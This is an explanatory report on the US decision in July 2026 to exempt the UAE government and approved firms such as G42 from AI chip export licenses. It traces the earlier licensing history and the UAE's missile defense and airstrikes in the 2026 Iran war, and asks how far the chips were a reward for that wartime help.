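# The Iran war and the US decision of July 2026 to widen the UAE's access to AI chips

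## AI chip export controls, the UAE and the 2026 Iran war

On July 10, 2026, the US Commerce Department changed its export rules so that the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and certain named companies could receive advanced AI chips without a license. The same rule moved the UAE, a small, rich oil state on the Persian Gulf, onto a list of closely trusted destinations, most of them long-standing US allies. One reason the department gave was the UAE's support for the United States, which had gone to war with Iran alongside Israel on February 28. No other state in the Middle East, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, has the same status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

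Newspapers presented the decision as a reward. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reported on July 14 that the UAE had won the chips after it flew dozens of air raids on Iran, shot down hundreds of missiles and helped to keep oil flowing through the Strait of Hormuz. Hindustan Times ran the syndicated article under the headline *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026). The Jerusalem Post wrote that Washington had granted the chips "in recognition of" the UAE's support, including for Operation Epic Fury, the US name for the campaign against Iran. Citing the Journal, the Post said experts thought the chip access alone could be worth billions of dollars.

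The Post's sentence combines two subjects that the official announcement treats separately. The announcement came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), gives the war as a reason for raising the UAE's general export status. Its separate paragraph on the chips cites an agreement on AI cooperation that the two governments reached in May 2025, nine months before the war.

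In November 2025, before the war, the department had already authorized G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). This leaves open how much of the UAE's chip access is due to the war.

### How the United States controls chip exports

A high-end AI chip performs huge numbers of calculations in parallel, and developers link tens of thousands of them to train and run the strongest AI models. US companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best chips. Armies and intelligence services can use the same computing power, so the US government has restricted sales to China since October 2022. It later extended the restrictions to countries from which it feared chips might reach China, including the UAE. Semafor reported that Abu Dhabi lobbied against the limits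 for years, but that earlier administrations worried about leaks.

In its last days the Biden administration issued a "diffusion rule" that would have rationed chips by sorting countries into tiers. Critics made a serious case that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese equipment instead, and that Gulf money was the best available way to expand the US AI industry. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, days before it would have taken effect, partly to open the way for exports to the Gulf.

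BIS controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which predate concerns about AI and cover civilian goods, "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses, and some military goods. The regulations put high-end AI chips and the servers built with them in a separate category, "advanced computing items". An export license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The exporter states what it wants to ship, to whom and for what purpose, and BIS can approve the request, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. Licenses for chips can take months, according to The Jerusalem Post. The delay hurts companies waiting for chips to fill their data centers, but the US government benefits from it, because a buyer who will need another license has a reason to behave well in the meantime.

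Goods remain subject to US jurisdiction after they leave the country. Sending a server from Texas to Abu Dhabi is an export. If the buyer then ships it to Malaysia, that is a re-export, and selling it to another firm inside the UAE is an in-country transfer. Either step can need its own authorization. BIS also distinguishes the ultimate consignee, the party abroad that receives the goods, from the end user, the party that finally uses them. The distinction matters because a respectable importer can pass equipment to someone the exporter was not allowed to supply. Officials call this diversion, and there are many opportunities for it in a trading hub like the UAE, with its ports, airports and free zones.

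Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. BIS sorts destinations into country groups. Country Group A:5 contains closely trusted destinations. Group D contains destinations of concern, in numbered columns by type of concern. D:3 covers chemical and biological weapons, D:4 covers missile technology, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. A country can appear in several columns, and the UAE was in D:3 and D:4 until July 10.

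A country's group also determines which license exceptions apply to it. A license exception is a standing permission to export a controlled item without applying for a license, as long as the exporter meets set conditions. One exception allows temporary exports, such as sending a product to be shown at a fair. The July rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), gives the example of a US manufacturer that wants to display a drone at a defense trade show in the UAE. While the UAE was in D:4, the manufacturer could not use this exception if the drone fell under missile controls, and needed another authorization to take it there.

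For members of A:5, the most valuable exception is License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers many sensitive items, some of them military. STA still comes with conditions and paperwork. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) explains that the rule widens the use of exceptions but leaves the underlying license requirements in place. It followed press reports that described the UAE's new access to military goods and satellites as license-free. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026) similarly cautions that the practical benefit will vary with the item, the user and the use.

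The most powerful chips formally require a license for every country, but BIS explained in the Federal Register that it enforces this only for certain destinations and companies. The destinations are certain countries of concern, including those in D:4. The companies are those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an arms embargo, wherever they operate, so a Chinese company's data center in a friendly country is still covered. The UAE needed licenses for AI chips because it was in D:4, a missile-related country list.

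Under BIS's ordinary enforcement policy, taking the UAE off that list would have freed nearly every chip buyer in the country from the license requirement at once. BIS instead kept the requirement for the UAE as a whole and exempted the UAE government and the companies it had approved. The chip access was therefore a separate choice from the upgrade in status. This matters to the question of motive because officials could have thanked an ally with the upgrade and kept every chip license in place.

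The exempted buyers are still subject to the EAR's bans on particular end users and end uses. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), a guide by the law firm Skadden, advises exporters to continue screening their customers for sanctions and keeping full records.

### The UAE and its AI companies

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates. Abu Dhabi, the largest, has most of the oil, and its ruler, Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is president of the federation. His brother Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, usually called Sheikh Tahnoon, is the national security adviser and chairs G42. G42 and its cloud computing business, Core42, which rents out computing power, are on the list of buyers that no longer need chip licenses, as Freifeld reported for Reuters in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). The list also includes US companies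 with operations in the UAE, among them Amazon, Apple and xAI. MGX, a state-backed company that invests in AI and that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, did not get the exemption, but BIS wrote that it intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX.

The same person oversees the country's security and chairs its main AI businesses. This makes it hard to separate the wartime partner from the chip customer when working out what the United States was rewarding in July.

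Abu Dhabi wants chips because it wants an economy that can outlast oil, and it has the money and energy to run data centers on a scale few other places can match. Its largest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi that G42 is building with US technology companies. The planned capacity is 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors, with the first 500 megawatts due in 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. A campus that size needs a steady supply of the best processors, which come from US companies. The embassy also says that the ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirmed the delivery of a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips in May 2026, two months before the rule.

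### The war from February to December 2026

US and Israeli forces bombed Iran intensively from February 28 until a ceasefire on April 8. On the first day they killed dozens of Iranian leaders, including Ali Khamenei, who had ruled for more than three decades. Over five weeks they destroyed Iran's small air force and nearly all of its navy, but Iran could still strike back with missiles and drones, as Al-Shalchi reported in *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched* (2026).

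In mid-June the United States and Iran reached an interim deal to extend the ceasefire by 60 days, reopen the Strait of Hormuz and begin nuclear talks, according to The Irish Times' *What is in the US-Iran deal* (2026). President Trump signed it on June 17. Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium and in return could immediately sell its oil freely, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).

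The deal began to break down within days. Washington accused Iran of attacking one of its cargo ships in the strait and bombed Iran again, and by June 27 Iran was attacking US sites in the Gulf. A US official then told RFE/RL that the two governments had agreed to stop (*US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*). That agreement also failed, and on July 10 Trump announced that talks would continue but the ceasefire was over (CNA, *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks*, 2026).

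The chip rule also came on July 10. The shared date is probably a coincidence, since a rule this technical takes time to draft. But the United States made its decision in the middle of the conflict, when it could still use the UAE's help, so calling the decision a "reward" may put too much emphasis on help the UAE had already given.

By late July, Oman and Qatar were brokering new talks between the US and Iran, while US officials indicated that Trump might still order more attacks (Eichner and Ben Ari, 2026, *US and Iran seek Hormuz compromise as Trump keeps military option open*). The two countries reached a second truce in August but no lasting agreement (Al-Monitor, 2026, *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff*). They were deadlocked when the interim deal's deadline passed on August 16 (Abdalla, 2026, *Stalemate on the strait as deadline for US-Iran agreement expires*).

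In October Iran was attacking ships again. Its Revolutionary Guard said on October 22 that it had hit four vessels near the strait, Brent crude reached $112 a barrel, and negotiators were discussing a seven-day ceasefire through intermediaries, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*.

There was still no settlement in December, and the data centers that will house the new chips are a short flight from Iran. A US naval blockade of Iran's ports and additional sanctions were weighing heavily on the country, according to Critical Threats' *Iran Update, December 1, 2026*. On December 7 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told the US broadcaster Tucker Carlson that war could erupt again "at any moment", but that a settlement was possible if Trump's aim was to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons (Iran International, *Araghchi tells Tucker Carlson war could erupt 'at any moment'*, 2026).

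### Official text, unnamed officials and inference

Much of the confusion in coverage of why the United States made this decision comes from mixing three quite different kinds of evidence.

The official text, mainly the rule and the press release, is the best evidence of who may buy what and of the reasons the government was willing to give publicly. It is much weaker evidence of motive, because a department that wants to justify a decision will list every respectable reason it has. BIS listed several, including trade, UAE investment in the United States, and decades of cooperation against Iran.

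Newspapers went further by using anonymous sources. The Journal learned from "several people familiar with the discussions" that G42 planned to become a US company. It also reported that UAE officials had taken their case for chips directly to the White House after the war began. Such reporting can reveal what officials leave out of public documents, but readers cannot check it, and anonymous sources often have a stake in the story. The Jerusalem Post and the Chinese news site Guancha, in *美国“论功行赏”* (2026), both took their accounts of the lobbying from the Journal, so they rely on the same sources and add little further evidence.

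Details can also change in translation. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that the UAE "has been a great partner with Iran", evidently meaning a partner to the United States in dealing with Iran. In Guancha's Chinese version, he complains that the UAE has long cooperated with Iran, which is nearly the opposite.

Analysts and legislators have drawn their own conclusions from the public facts. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) called the loosening of the controls significant and found it unclear what the United States had got in return. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, pointed to Sheikh Tahnoon's financial ties to the president and suggested that the UAE might have bought its access illegally, The Jerusalem Post reported. The White House denied any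 conflict of interest. Such inferences may well be right, but the few public facts support more than one explanation.

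## Chip sales to the UAE before July 2026

Until the summer of 2023, Nvidia could sell its best AI chips to the UAE without a license. That August, it disclosed in a quarterly filing that the US government now required licenses for some sales of its A100 and H100 chips, its strongest at the time, to customers in "some countries in the Middle East". Nvidia did not name the countries, according to Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips to some countries*.

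The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a broader requirement in October. The requirement covered, among others, every country in Group D:4 that was not also in a trusted group such as A:5. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* used the UAE as its example of a country the change would cover.

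UAE officials were complaining about their country group more than a year before the war, and the upgrade of July 2026 met their request for a better one. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in late 2024 one official told visiting American researchers it was unfair to put the UAE in D:4 with Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen, and objected to being "grouped with our crazy neighbors". The official added that Washington gave individual companies clear instructions but had never given the country a road map for moving up.

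### Microsoft's deal with G42

The license requirement gave US officials leverage over G42, which had Chinese investments and used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. G42 agreed to cut its ties with Huawei, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The two companies also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", a contract between them written in consultation with the US and UAE governments. It commits them to meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and customer vetting, according to a November 2025 Microsoft blog post. The deal also reportedly forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and G42 needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or militaries, according to CSIS.

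Chips reached the UAE slowly. In late 2024 the Biden administration reportedly approved chip exports to a Microsoft-operated data center there. Microsoft wrote that its licenses from the Biden years had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country. For comparison, executives told CSIS researchers that G42 and its data center company, Khazna, were building three sites for Microsoft with room for nearly 100,000 H100s, which are much more powerful than A100s.

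The arrangement still established a way to sell chips to the UAE that officials in Washington could accept. An American company ran the computers, G42 supplied the buildings, and BIS decided on each batch. G42 wanted more, and one of its executives complained to the researchers that the cost of compliance was driving customers to competitors with looser rules.

### The Diffusion Rule and the May 2025 framework

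The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, issued on January 13, 2025, would have capped chip sales to the UAE, although companies that accepted security commitments could have avoided the national limits. On May 13, two days before the rule was to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw it, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told officials not to enforce it, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

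Withdrawing the caps removed a future limit on the UAE's chip purchases but did not make any more chips available, because the caps had never applied. The 2023 license requirement stayed in place.

On May 15, 2025, during a tour of the Gulf, President Trump joined the UAE's president in Abu Dhabi for the unveiling of the 5-gigawatt campus. The two governments presented it as part of a new "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". BIS cited this agreement 14 months later when it exempted buyers in the UAE from chip licenses. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described a site of 10 square miles with a first phase of 1 gigawatt. G42 would build the campus and US companies would help to operate it. The UAE promised strict measures against diversion, and the two governments planned to tighten checks on who could use the computers. They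 reserved access for large US cloud companies and other approved providers.

The announcement did not include a number of chips. The widely quoted figure of 500,000 a year comes from unnamed sources describing a draft. Two of them told Reuters that the UAE could import that many of Nvidia's most advanced chips each year from 2025 until at least 2027, and possibly until 2030. G42 would get a fifth, or 100,000 a year, and US companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would get the rest (Freifeld, *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*).

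Bloomberg's sources gave the same annual figure and split, and said G42's share over the life of the deal would equal 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, about four times what the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would have allowed it (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*). If the deal ran for three years, G42 would receive 300,000 chips, so the sources were probably counting each new chip as three to five H100s. By the same rough arithmetic, the Diffusion Rule would have let G42 buy about 75,000 of the newer chips, which is a useful baseline for judging what it later got.

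Washington had arrived at 500,000 quickly. At one point before the trip, the plan had been to approve about 100,000 chips a year for the whole country, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg article. According to one of Freifeld's sources, the negotiators left it to a working group that did not yet exist to define an "advanced" chip and write the security requirements.

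### Why the chips did not flow

After May 2025 the UAE had a framework for chip sales and a widely reported number, but every shipment still needed a license from BIS, and the officials who had to approve the licenses disagreed with one another.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wanted to move fast, arguing that China was catching up and that a country refused American chips would buy Chinese ones. Huawei was courting customers in the UAE, but it was offering only a few thousand older-model chips, plus remote access to better machines in China. Sacks saw Huawei's interest as a reason to hurry, while other Trump officials saw the size of the offer as a sign that Huawei could not yet compete, NDTV reported. The other officials' view seems better supported, at least for 2025, because a few thousand older chips would not have been enough for what the UAE wanted to build.

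Some officials thought that the United States had raised the number to 500,000 without getting enough in return, particularly on China, and that the May agreement lacked detailed security conditions. Republicans in Congress also had doubts. Hawkins and colleagues reported that John Moolenaar, the top Republican on the House's China committee, called for "verifiable guardrails" before any agreement moved forward.

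Selling chips directly to G42 was disputed separately, because it would let a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser decide who may use them, whereas Microsoft makes that decision for the chips it owns and answers to American courts. Sacks played this down, noting that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips. But a few weeks after the Gulf trip, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers that allies could buy chips "provided they're run by an approved American data center operator". Applied strictly, that condition would have stopped G42 from running its own fifth of the chips.

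In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the deal was on hold while officials weighed new terms, and that the Commerce Department did not plan to approve any chips for G42. Middle East Eye's *US officials do not want to sell advanced AI chips to company* summarized the report and noted that Trump would have the final word.

G42 responded by promoting its security, telling Semafor that it could safely own the best chips as well as house them. But it had little more to offer, because its existing measures already met industry standards, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). The same article quoted another explanation from the risk analyst Rachel Ziemba, who thought that the administration might simply have "bandwidth issues". Both explanations could be true, since an understaffed office will tend to leave its most disputed applications until last.

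### The licenses of autumn 2025

In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that BIS had issued its first licenses under the May agreement, for Nvidia chips worth several billion dollars. The buyers were American companies with facilities in the UAE, including Oracle, and G42 received nothing. A US official said in NDTV's version of the article that the licenses came after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States. Neither government said how many chips the licenses covered.

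Microsoft was probably one of the unnamed buyers. In November it disclosed that in September it had become the first company under Trump to get licenses to ship chips to the UAE. The licenses covered the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, this time as GB300s, the top product in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The number of chips Microsoft could ship was much smaller, because one GB300 does the work of many A100s, which were first sold in 2020.

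On November 19, the Commerce Department authorized exports to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, reversing the position that the Journal had reported in July. Both would receive approval to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

The figure of 35,000 chips almost certainly applied to each company, not to the two combined. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, used the word "each", and a day later Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) repeated that each company would get computing power equal to 35,000 GB300s. Leber and colleagues evidently understood it the same way, since they calculated that the chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center in each country. The words "equivalent"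 and "up to" mean that the department capped computing power. A company could reach the cap with a different number of other chips, and neither had to buy the full amount.

The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. It wrote that BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance, so some details may still have been unsettled when it announced the approvals. G42 said in a press release that the chips would run inside its "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of security rules and controls it had developed under BIS guidelines.

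This was a breakthrough for G42 because it could now own the chips, but the quantity was disappointing. The 35,000 chips were about a third of the 100,000 a year in the draft deal, and less than half of the roughly 75,000 that the Biden rule would have allowed it through 2027, if Bloomberg's sources were right. Talal Al Kaissi, G42's main negotiator with the Commerce Department, said that the campus was "going to require a lot more", according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025).

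The campus's projected demand for chips supports Al Kaissi's point. If 35,000 chips fill 100 megawatts, the full campus would need about 1.75 million. Even the first stage would need more than G42's license covered, although US companies were to supply many of the chips. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, had planned for 200 megawatts in 2026 (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025), and the embassy later raised that figure to 500.

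### G42's assurance framework

The 35,000 approved chips had not yet been delivered when G42 tried to make the next approval easier. On February 23, 2026, five days before the war, it announced what it called an assurance framework for American chips. In January, the UAE had joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, and G42 presented the framework as a model for the other members.

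The Regulated Technology Environment already contained fairly conventional controls. G42 screens staff, restricts physical and electronic access, logs activity and keeps regulated computers apart from other systems. Under the new framework, G42 would also verify where each chip was and who controlled it, and would use cryptography to track computing work down to single tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. US officials could follow all this through a shared "common operating picture", so in theory they would no longer have to rely on occasional audits and G42's word.

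In February, G42 announced only its "intent to develop and implement" the framework and gave no date for completing it. The next day Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, praised it before a House committee as a "pilot for a potential model on a voluntary basis", as quoted by Combs in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI*. A company that volunteers to do the tracking can stop when it likes, while a company whose license requires tracking would violate the license by stopping.

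US and Emirati officials met on March 26, almost four weeks into the war, to discuss export controls. Afterwards the State Department restated its commitment to "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department described the Regulated Technology Environment as already operational but wrote that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, a tracking system. The UAE Embassy's website describes that system as if it were already running, though it also calls it a pilot. The State Department's more modest description is safer to rely on, since the embassy is trying to reassure American readers.

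The statement also suggests that the war had not yet changed US policy on chips. A month into the fighting, the US was still offering access subject to security conditions, as it had in November.

### The first shipment

On May 8, 2026, Ambassador Al Otaiba announced at an event in Washington that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived and more would follow, but did not say how many, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). Microsoft had already been running thousands of advanced Nvidia chips in the country, so the ambassador presumably meant the first under the new partnership, or the first for an Emirati owner.

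It is also unclear who received the chips. Leber and colleagues wrote that they went to G42, and UAE Preferred's *UAE Receives First Shipment of US Advanced AI Chips* linked them to G42 and to Stargate UAE, the part of the campus meant for OpenAI. But Essaid's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* connected the shipment to a wider national effort that includes Aleria, another Emirati AI company, which had completed a large deal with Nvidia in March. Aleria is an affiliate of a holding company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, so the chips may have gone to one of Tahnoon's businesses either way.

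Nearly six months had passed since the November authorization. The war disrupted shipping in the Gulf, which may explain part of the delay, but delays had drawn complaints before the war. In January the Middle East Institute had urged Washington to set a fixed timeline for delivery after approval, because chips lose much of their value when the next generation comes out.

The table compares the draft deal with the licenses and deliveries that companies or officials have disclosed. The rows use different units, so they cannot be added together.

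| Buyer | Draft deal, May 2025 | Licensed before the war | Known deliveries before July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | Probably some or all of the "first batch"; no number |
| Microsoft | A share of 400,000 a year | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s under Biden and 60,400 under Trump | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s; later deliveries undisclosed |
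| Oracle and other US companies | A share of 400,000 a year | Part of "several billion dollars" of chips; no number | Undisclosed |

### Where things stood when the war began

By February 28, 2026, the two governments had agreed on the campus and G42 was building it. American companies had licenses to fill part of it with chips. The US government had also conceded the most disputed point, that G42 could own advanced chips itself. All of this came before the UAE did anything in the war, so none of it can be a reward for wartime help.

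Saudi Arabia had done just as well up to this point. In November the Commerce Department gave Humain and G42 the same ceiling and conditions. Eight months later only the UAE got the exemption and the higher status. The May 2025 framework alone cannot easily explain that difference, because Saudi Arabia also had an AI partnership with Washington. Other possible explanations include the war, the UAE's investments, and its business ties to the president's family.

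When the fighting started, the UAE still lacked a large, predictable supply of chips. G42 had no known license for any chips beyond the first 35,000, and no Emirati company had publicly confirmed receiving even those. The country was still in Group D:4, so each further purchase required another application to BIS, with new conditions and no deadline for an answer. Infighting in the administration was still holding up exports at the start of the summer, according to Leber and colleagues, and Emirati leaders were losing patience.

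## The UAE's part in the war against Iran

The evidence for the UAE's help in the war is strongest for the interception of missiles and drones, because the UAE's defense ministry published running totals. Most of the evidence for the airstrikes on Iran comes from anonymous sources. There is very little evidence about what the UAE did to keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, although The Wall Street Journal counted that as part of the UAE's help.

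### Missile and drone defense

Iran began firing at the UAE soon after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. By March 3 the UAE had detected just over 1,000 Iranian missiles and drones, according to Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026), an article for the defense publisher Janes. That was more than a third of the total the UAE's defense ministry counted up to early May.

The table shows how the ministry's totals grew. The figures in the second row come from the Emirati newspaper Aletihad and probably date from March 10. Those in the third come from Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تعاملت مع 12 صاروخاً باليستياً و3 صواريخ جوالة* (2026).

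| Total up to | Ballistic missiles | Cruise missiles | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | 186 detected, 172 intercepted | 8 detected | 812 detected |
| About March 10 | 262 detected: 241 destroyed, 19 fell into the sea, 2 hit the UAE | 8 detected, all destroyed | 1,475 detected: 1,385 intercepted, 90 fell inside the UAE |
| May 4 | 549 "engaged" | 29 "engaged" | 2,260 "engaged" |

In March the ministry counted the weapons it had destroyed separately from those that got through, which gives a success rate of 92% against ballistic missiles and 94% against drones. By May it reported only how many weapons its defenses had "engaged", so nobody can calculate a rate for the whole war from these totals. In a March op-ed for American readers, the UAE's ambassador in Washington put the success rate at more than 95% (Otaiba, *The U.A.E. Stands Up to Iran*, 2026), slightly higher than the ministry's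 figures from about two weeks earlier.

By May 4 the attacks had killed 13 people and injured 227. The ministry listed three of the dead as "martyrs", one of them a Moroccan civilian working for the armed forces. The other ten were civilians from Pakistan, Nepal, Bangladesh, India, Egypt and the Palestinian territories.

Israel helped defend the UAE. After a call with the UAE's president, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu sent a battery of Iron Dome, Israel's short-range air defense system, with several dozen soldiers to operate it. Israeli officials said the battery shot down dozens of Iranian missiles and was the first Israel had sent to another country, according to Axios' *Israel sent "Iron Dome" system and troops to UAE during Iran war* (2026). Israeli jets also bombed short-range missiles in southern Iran before Iran could fire them at the Gulf. These details come from unnamed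 officials, but Mike Huckabee, the US ambassador to Israel, confirmed the Iron Dome deployment at a conference in Tel Aviv, as Michigan Public's *Kuwait says Iran attacked an island* (2026) reported.

Shooting down these weapons helped the United States, which has forces stationed in the UAE. But the UAE was defending its own cities and would have done so whatever Washington offered. Its neighbors defended themselves too, and by June 10 the Gulf states together had intercepted more than 7,000 Iranian missiles and drones, according to the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the bloc of six Arab monarchies that includes the UAE (Gulf Times, *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones*, 2026). The UAE's total would be roughly 40% of that.

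### The airstrikes on Iran

On March 3, two sources told Axios that the UAE was considering strikes on Iranian missile sites. One of them called such strikes "active defensive measures" and said the country had so far "not been involved in the war in any way" (Axios, *UAE considers striking Iranian missile sites as regional war spreads*, 2026).

The Wall Street Journal was the first to report, on May 11, that the UAE had attacked Iran. Its sources said that the UAE had struck a refinery on Iran's Lavan Island in early April, around the time President Trump announced the ceasefire. One of them said that Washington had quietly welcomed the strikes. AFP could not verify the report, according to L'Orient Today's *UAE attacked Iran last month, WSJ reports* (2026), and neither could Reuters, according to Aaj News' *UAE carried out military strikes on Iran* (2026).

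On May 29 the Journal described a much larger campaign, in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. "People familiar with the matter" said that the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes, from the first days of the war through the day after the ceasefire announcement. Besides Lavan, the targets included the port city of Bandar Abbas, the islands of Qeshm and Abu Musa in the Strait of Hormuz, and the Asaluyeh petrochemical complex. The UAE coordinated the attacks with the United States and Israel, and both supplied intelligence.

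Some evidence for the attack on Lavan comes from Iran. Iran reported a strike there on April 8, according to All Israel News' *UAE conducted covert strikes on Iranian oil facilities* (2026). Iranian media blamed the UAE at the time and thought its French-made Mirage jets had probably carried out the attack, according to *UAE Has Secretly Launched Attacks Against Iran*, from the advocacy site Antiwar.com. The Journal's sources and the Iranian media had very different reasons to name the UAE, so the UAE probably did attack Lavan. The total of "dozens" comes from the Journal alone, and the many later articles that mention it repeat the Journal's figure.

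Even if the total is right, the UAE's contribution to the bombing was small. The United States and Israel carried out more than 20,000 strikes, so even 100 by the UAE would have added only half a percent. The Journal called the Emirati strikes "largely symbolic".

Some of the UAE's strikes were retaliation for Iranian attacks on its own oil and gas facilities rather than help for the US. The strike on Asaluyeh, which the UAE carried out with Israel, provoked so much international criticism that the US asked Israel to stop attacking energy sites. In early April Saudi Arabia complained to Washington that the Emirati attacks might lead Iran to hit energy facilities across the region, and it wanted the US to press the UAE to stop.

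### Oil and the Strait of Hormuz

Iran throttled traffic through the Strait of Hormuz from early March. Later that month Otaiba wrote that the UAE was ready to join an international effort to reopen the strait and keep it open. On April 1 the Journal cited Arab officials who said the UAE was preparing to help open it by force and would become the first Gulf state to fight Iran (BB.LV, *UAE Ready to Help the US Force Open the Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). According to UNN's *UAE ready to join in forceful opening of Strait of Hormuz*, the UAE was considering clearing mines and taking control of Iranian-held islands, and wanted an international coalition for the task. The UAE also backed draft UN resolutions that would have authorized force.

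These were offers and proposals, and it is unclear how much oil they moved. The UAE's own oil output had fallen by more than half by April 1 because the strait was effectively closed, according to Torre News' *Gulf nation could join fight against Iran* (2026). The article is a repost from the Russian state outlet RT, so it deserves some caution.

The Journal may have meant that Emirati tankers kept sailing despite the danger. Nukta's *UAE accuses Iran of firing 2 ballistic missiles* (2026) reports that tankers belonging to ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, were attacked repeatedly in the weeks before August 18, so the company was evidently still sending them out. But those attacks seem to have come after the chip rule, which makes them weak evidence of what the UAE had done by July 10.

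### Bases, intelligence and money

Before the war, the Gulf states said they would not let anyone use their bases or airspace to attack Iran. The Journal reported in its May 29 article that some changed this policy after Iran began firing at them, but it did not say which ones. The UAE was probably among them, since a country that was bombing Iran itself would have had little reason to keep American aircraft out of its airspace.

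The reports on intelligence mostly describe help the UAE received. The United States and Israel gave it information for its strikes, and the heads of Israel's foreign and domestic intelligence services visited secretly to coordinate. The clearest case of the UAE passing intelligence to others came in July, when it gave Bahrain and Kuwait information on targets in Iran and protected their jets in the air.

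The UAE also put economic pressure on Iran, which had long relied on Dubai to get around Western sanctions. The UAE closed schools and clubs in Dubai that were linked to Tehran and denied Iranians visas and transit. No other Gulf state had given Iran a comparable way around sanctions, so Washington may have found it harder to get this kind of pressure from another country than to get a few dozen airstrikes.

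### What the UAE admitted and what Iran alleged

The UAE publicized its air defense and avoided discussing its attacks. On April 2 it dismissed reports of "a shift in the UAE's posture" as misleading and said it maintained "a defensive posture" (Free Malaysia Today, *UAE denies report of joining US-led war plan to open Hormuz*, 2026). If the Journal's later reporting is right, the UAE had by then been bombing Iran for weeks. It may have counted airstrikes as defensive, as the source who spoke to Axios in March had done.

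When the Journal asked about the dozens of strikes, the foreign ministry replied only that Iran was "fully responsible for these terrorist attacks and their repercussions". H.A. Hellyer of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, had said earlier in May that Abu Dhabi had not confirmed what it had targeted, "or even if they have targeted" anything (RUSI, *The U.A.E. Has Been Secretly Carrying Out Attacks on Iran*, 2026). In late July the news agency JNS still described the strikes as unacknowledged.

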